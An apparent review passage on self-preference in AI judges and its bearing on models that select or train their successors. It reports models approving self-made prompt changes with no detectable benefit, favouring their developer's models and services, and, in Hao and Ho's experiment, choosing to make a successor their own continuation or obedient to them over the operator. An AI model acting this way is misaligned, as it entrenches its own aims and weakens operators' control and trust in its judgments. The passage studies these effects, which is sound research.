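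Selection alone can increase measured self-bias, even in a judge that doesn't favor its own text. Suppose a judge scores equally good answers with random errors that have a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, it will overrate the best-scoring of four answers by about 5 points and the best-scoring of 32 by about 10. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when models picked the best of several of their own translations. The self-bias of Llama 2 7B rose from 8.75 with one candidate to 20.9 with 32.

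Another of their experiments is better evidence that models prefer their own style. Three models paraphrased an outside system's translations and treated the paraphrases as improvements, although they were worse. When a separate model with access to the correct translation supplied the feedback instead, self-bias fell sharply and the translations improved. As in the illustration, outside information limited the effect of the model's own judgment.

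Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, tested newer models on a task closer to self-modification. Each of six models rewrote its own system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. The model drafted a new version, tested it in conversations and decided whether to adopt it, repeating this until it declared itself finished or reached a limit, normally 20 rounds. Over nine runs, GPT-4o adopted 243 of its 252 drafts. Stroganov extended one of these runs, and it was still producing changes after 101 rounds. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 71.6% of its drafts and stopped by itself in every run.

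Stroganov then checked a sample of the changes five of the models had made when asked to improve themselves. Each model answered its own test questions under the old prompt and again under the new one. Using the old prompt, the same model then compared the two answers blind and in both orders.

| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No consistent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
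| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o had adopted all 20 of its changes, yet each of its blind verdicts flipped when the order of the answers changed. The other results are less certain. If old and new prompts were equally likely to win, a split at least as uneven as GPT-5.1's would occur about 23% of the time, and one at least as uneven as Opus's about 7% of the time.

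The result shows that a model can keep approving its own changes even when it can't detect any benefit in a blind comparison. This isn't self-preference as defined earlier, because the model wrote the new prompt and usually the old one too. Knowing that a draft was its latest attempt may have led the model to judge it more favorably, as author labels do, but the instruction to improve may also have encouraged it to change something. The models changed only their prompts, not their weights (the numbers learned in training).

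### Models trained on the judge's text

A model acting as a judge can also favour other models that were trained on its text. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They then trained separate copies of two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three models that had written the answers judged the trained copies against each other on two chatbot benchmarks.

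The measure compares how two judges rate the same student:

leakage = (win rate under its teacher − win rate under the other judge) / (sum of the two win rates)

Li and colleagues average this over the two students in a pair. If each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, the score is 20%. As with family preference, comparing judges on the same answers controls for their quality but can't show which judge is right.

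For the Mistral students, leakage was 23.6% between GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% between Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% between GPT-4o and Llama. For the Qwen students, the same pairs scored 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%. Leakage was large only in the pairs that included Gemini, so the effect may depend on how much the two teachers' preferences differ. GPT-4o and Llama may prefer similar styles.

Further tests used the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini and varied the link between the judge and the training data.

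| Link between judge and student | Leakage |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge wrote them, using the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A student of the judge wrote them, using different prompts | 22.3% |
| A model from the same series as the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from another series in the judge's family wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only picked the better of two answers for training | 5.2% |
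| The judge's answers served as examples in the prompt, without training | −2.7% |

The two results for students of the judge are the most directly relevant to successors. The new model's training data contained none of the judge's own text, yet almost all of the judge's advantage remained after an extra generation. The result for picked answers is more relevant to a model that selects training data. Training on answers the judge had chosen passed on much less of the advantage than training on answers it had written, at least in a single round of training.

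Recognition is unlikely to explain the leakage. Judges asked to identify their students' text were right 29.8% to 53.2% of the time, near or below chance. A small classifier told the three groups of students apart with 82.4% accuracy, so the texts did carry traces of the teachers. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions. These results fit the familiarity account better, though Li and colleagues did not measure perplexity in these tests.

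### Choosing models and services

In *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model working on a long task could pass parts of it to other models in a pool of 11 from seven developers. The researchers compared the share of this work that went to models from the same developer with the share expected from random choice. For example, a model whose developer has three models in the pool can choose from ten others, two of them from its own developer, so the expected share is 20%.

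GPT-5.5 chose OpenAI models 3.65 times as often as random choice would, but this figure is based on only 52 choices. The ratio was 1.53 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 1.48 for Gemini-3-Flash, each with 594 choices. Anthropic's models were neutral, and Gemini-3.1-Pro chose Google models less often than random choice would, with a ratio of 0.70. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) also reports that coordinating models gave helpers from their own family about 20 percentage points more than an even split.

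These ratios don't control for ability, so a model may choose relatives because they suit the task. The models also saw names rather than anonymous work, so reputation could have affected their choices. Without descriptions of the other models, they picked the one with the best record on the relevant skill only 14.2% of the time. Making descriptions available on request raised this to 29.5%, but average performance on the tasks hardly changed. A bias in such choices could therefore go unnoticed in the final results.

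A model's design choices can also favour its developer. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 kinds of programming task that needed an outside service, such as data storage or messaging. Several companies offered comparable services for each task. They measured bias as how much more often a model used its provider's services than three models with no ties to those companies did. When writing code directly, six of ten models showed a significant bias of up to 18.8 percentage points. When models built whole projects, the largest bias was 39.2 points.

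Early choices often recurred in later files. In the strongest case, when the first file used the provider's service, 90.3% of later files for unrelated tasks used that provider too. A model that always favours one provider would produce the same pattern, so this doesn't show that the first choice caused the later ones. Still, a preference that people might overlook in one file can shape a whole system. The bias is towards the provider's services rather than the model's own text, and could come from training data about the provider's products.

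### Choosing a successor

In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) report the experiment closest to a model's choice of successor. They trained five open models on statements about what "I" refers to. One version of each model learned to identify with its weights, and others with the running process, the model family, the goal it pursues or its preferences. The training texts contained no intentions or value judgments.

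Each model then faced a hypothetical scenario in which it had developed a more capable successor, and its operator would soon retire the old model and keep a backup. It could train the successor to be its own continuation, to obey the old model before the operator, or to follow the operator.

| What the model identifies with | Own continuation | Obeys the old model | Follows the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
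| No added training | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| Running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Model family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

Models without added training almost always left control with the operator. This changed when a model identified with something that a successor could share. So training a model to describe itself in a certain way can change its stated choice about successors, even if the training never mentions successors.

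In one scenario, models decided which characteristics a successor should have. Those that identified with their family, goal or preferences kept that characteristic in 94% to 98% of answers. But models without added training kept their current preferences just as often, in 98%. The trained models may therefore have favoured keeping an existing configuration, whatever they identified with, so these choices don't show that they were trying to preserve themselves.

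All the choices were hypothetical and came from a fixed list, and each version was trained only once. The experiment didn't measure whether these models favoured their own text, so its results don't show whether self-preference in judging is related to choices about successors.

### From style to errors and aims

The concern about successors extends Panickssery and colleagues' warning about models that train on their own feedback. A model that selects successors by reading their outputs could pass on its style, which is visible in those outputs, and its errors, because it won't reject faults it doesn't detect. If its aims affect which outputs it rates highly, successors that share those aims might also have an advantage.

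Sceptics reply that the measured effects are mostly small and vary in direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, disfavoured its own answers in one controlled test. Their main objection is that the effects concern text, and two models can write alike while pursuing different goals. In Stroganov's study, models could rewrite their prompts with no assigned goal, and a search of all 134 resulting prompts found no language about domination, deception or seeking power. This gives the sceptics some support, but a word search can't detect an aim that a model doesn't state, and the study did not test how the models would act.

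Repeated selection can make a small bias matter, so the size of the bias is a weaker objection than it seems. The variation in its direction is a stronger objection, because using several different judges could cancel much of the effect, though not a preference or an error that all the judges share.

The argument about aims needs several steps, and the evidence becomes thinner at each one.

| Step | Evidence | Gap |
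|---|---|---|
| A judge favours its own text beyond its quality | Controlled tests find this in some judges | Direction and size vary by judge and task |
| It also favours models that resemble it | Li and colleagues; Awuni and colleagues | The judges compared answers and did not choose a model to deploy |
| The resemblance survives further training | Li and colleagues, over one extra generation | Longer chains |
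| Repeated choices make such models more common | The arithmetic of the illustration | None of these experiments counts own-kind models over many rounds |
| The judge favours successors with its own aims | Hypothetical choices in Hao and Ho, mostly after special training | No link to a preference for its own text |
| The successors act on those aims | None from these experiments | The whole step |

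Errors are a more immediate concern than aims. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models that shared their mistakes. If such a judge selected each new model without an outside test, the shared mistakes could persist even if the judge had no self-preference.

The same reasoning could apply to mistaken aims that a judge and a candidate share. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of systems that improve themselves, treats as an open question whether authorised goals and limits would survive a long series of revisions. It adds that when a revised system takes over choosing later successors, developers have to recheck any guarantees they established for the previous system.
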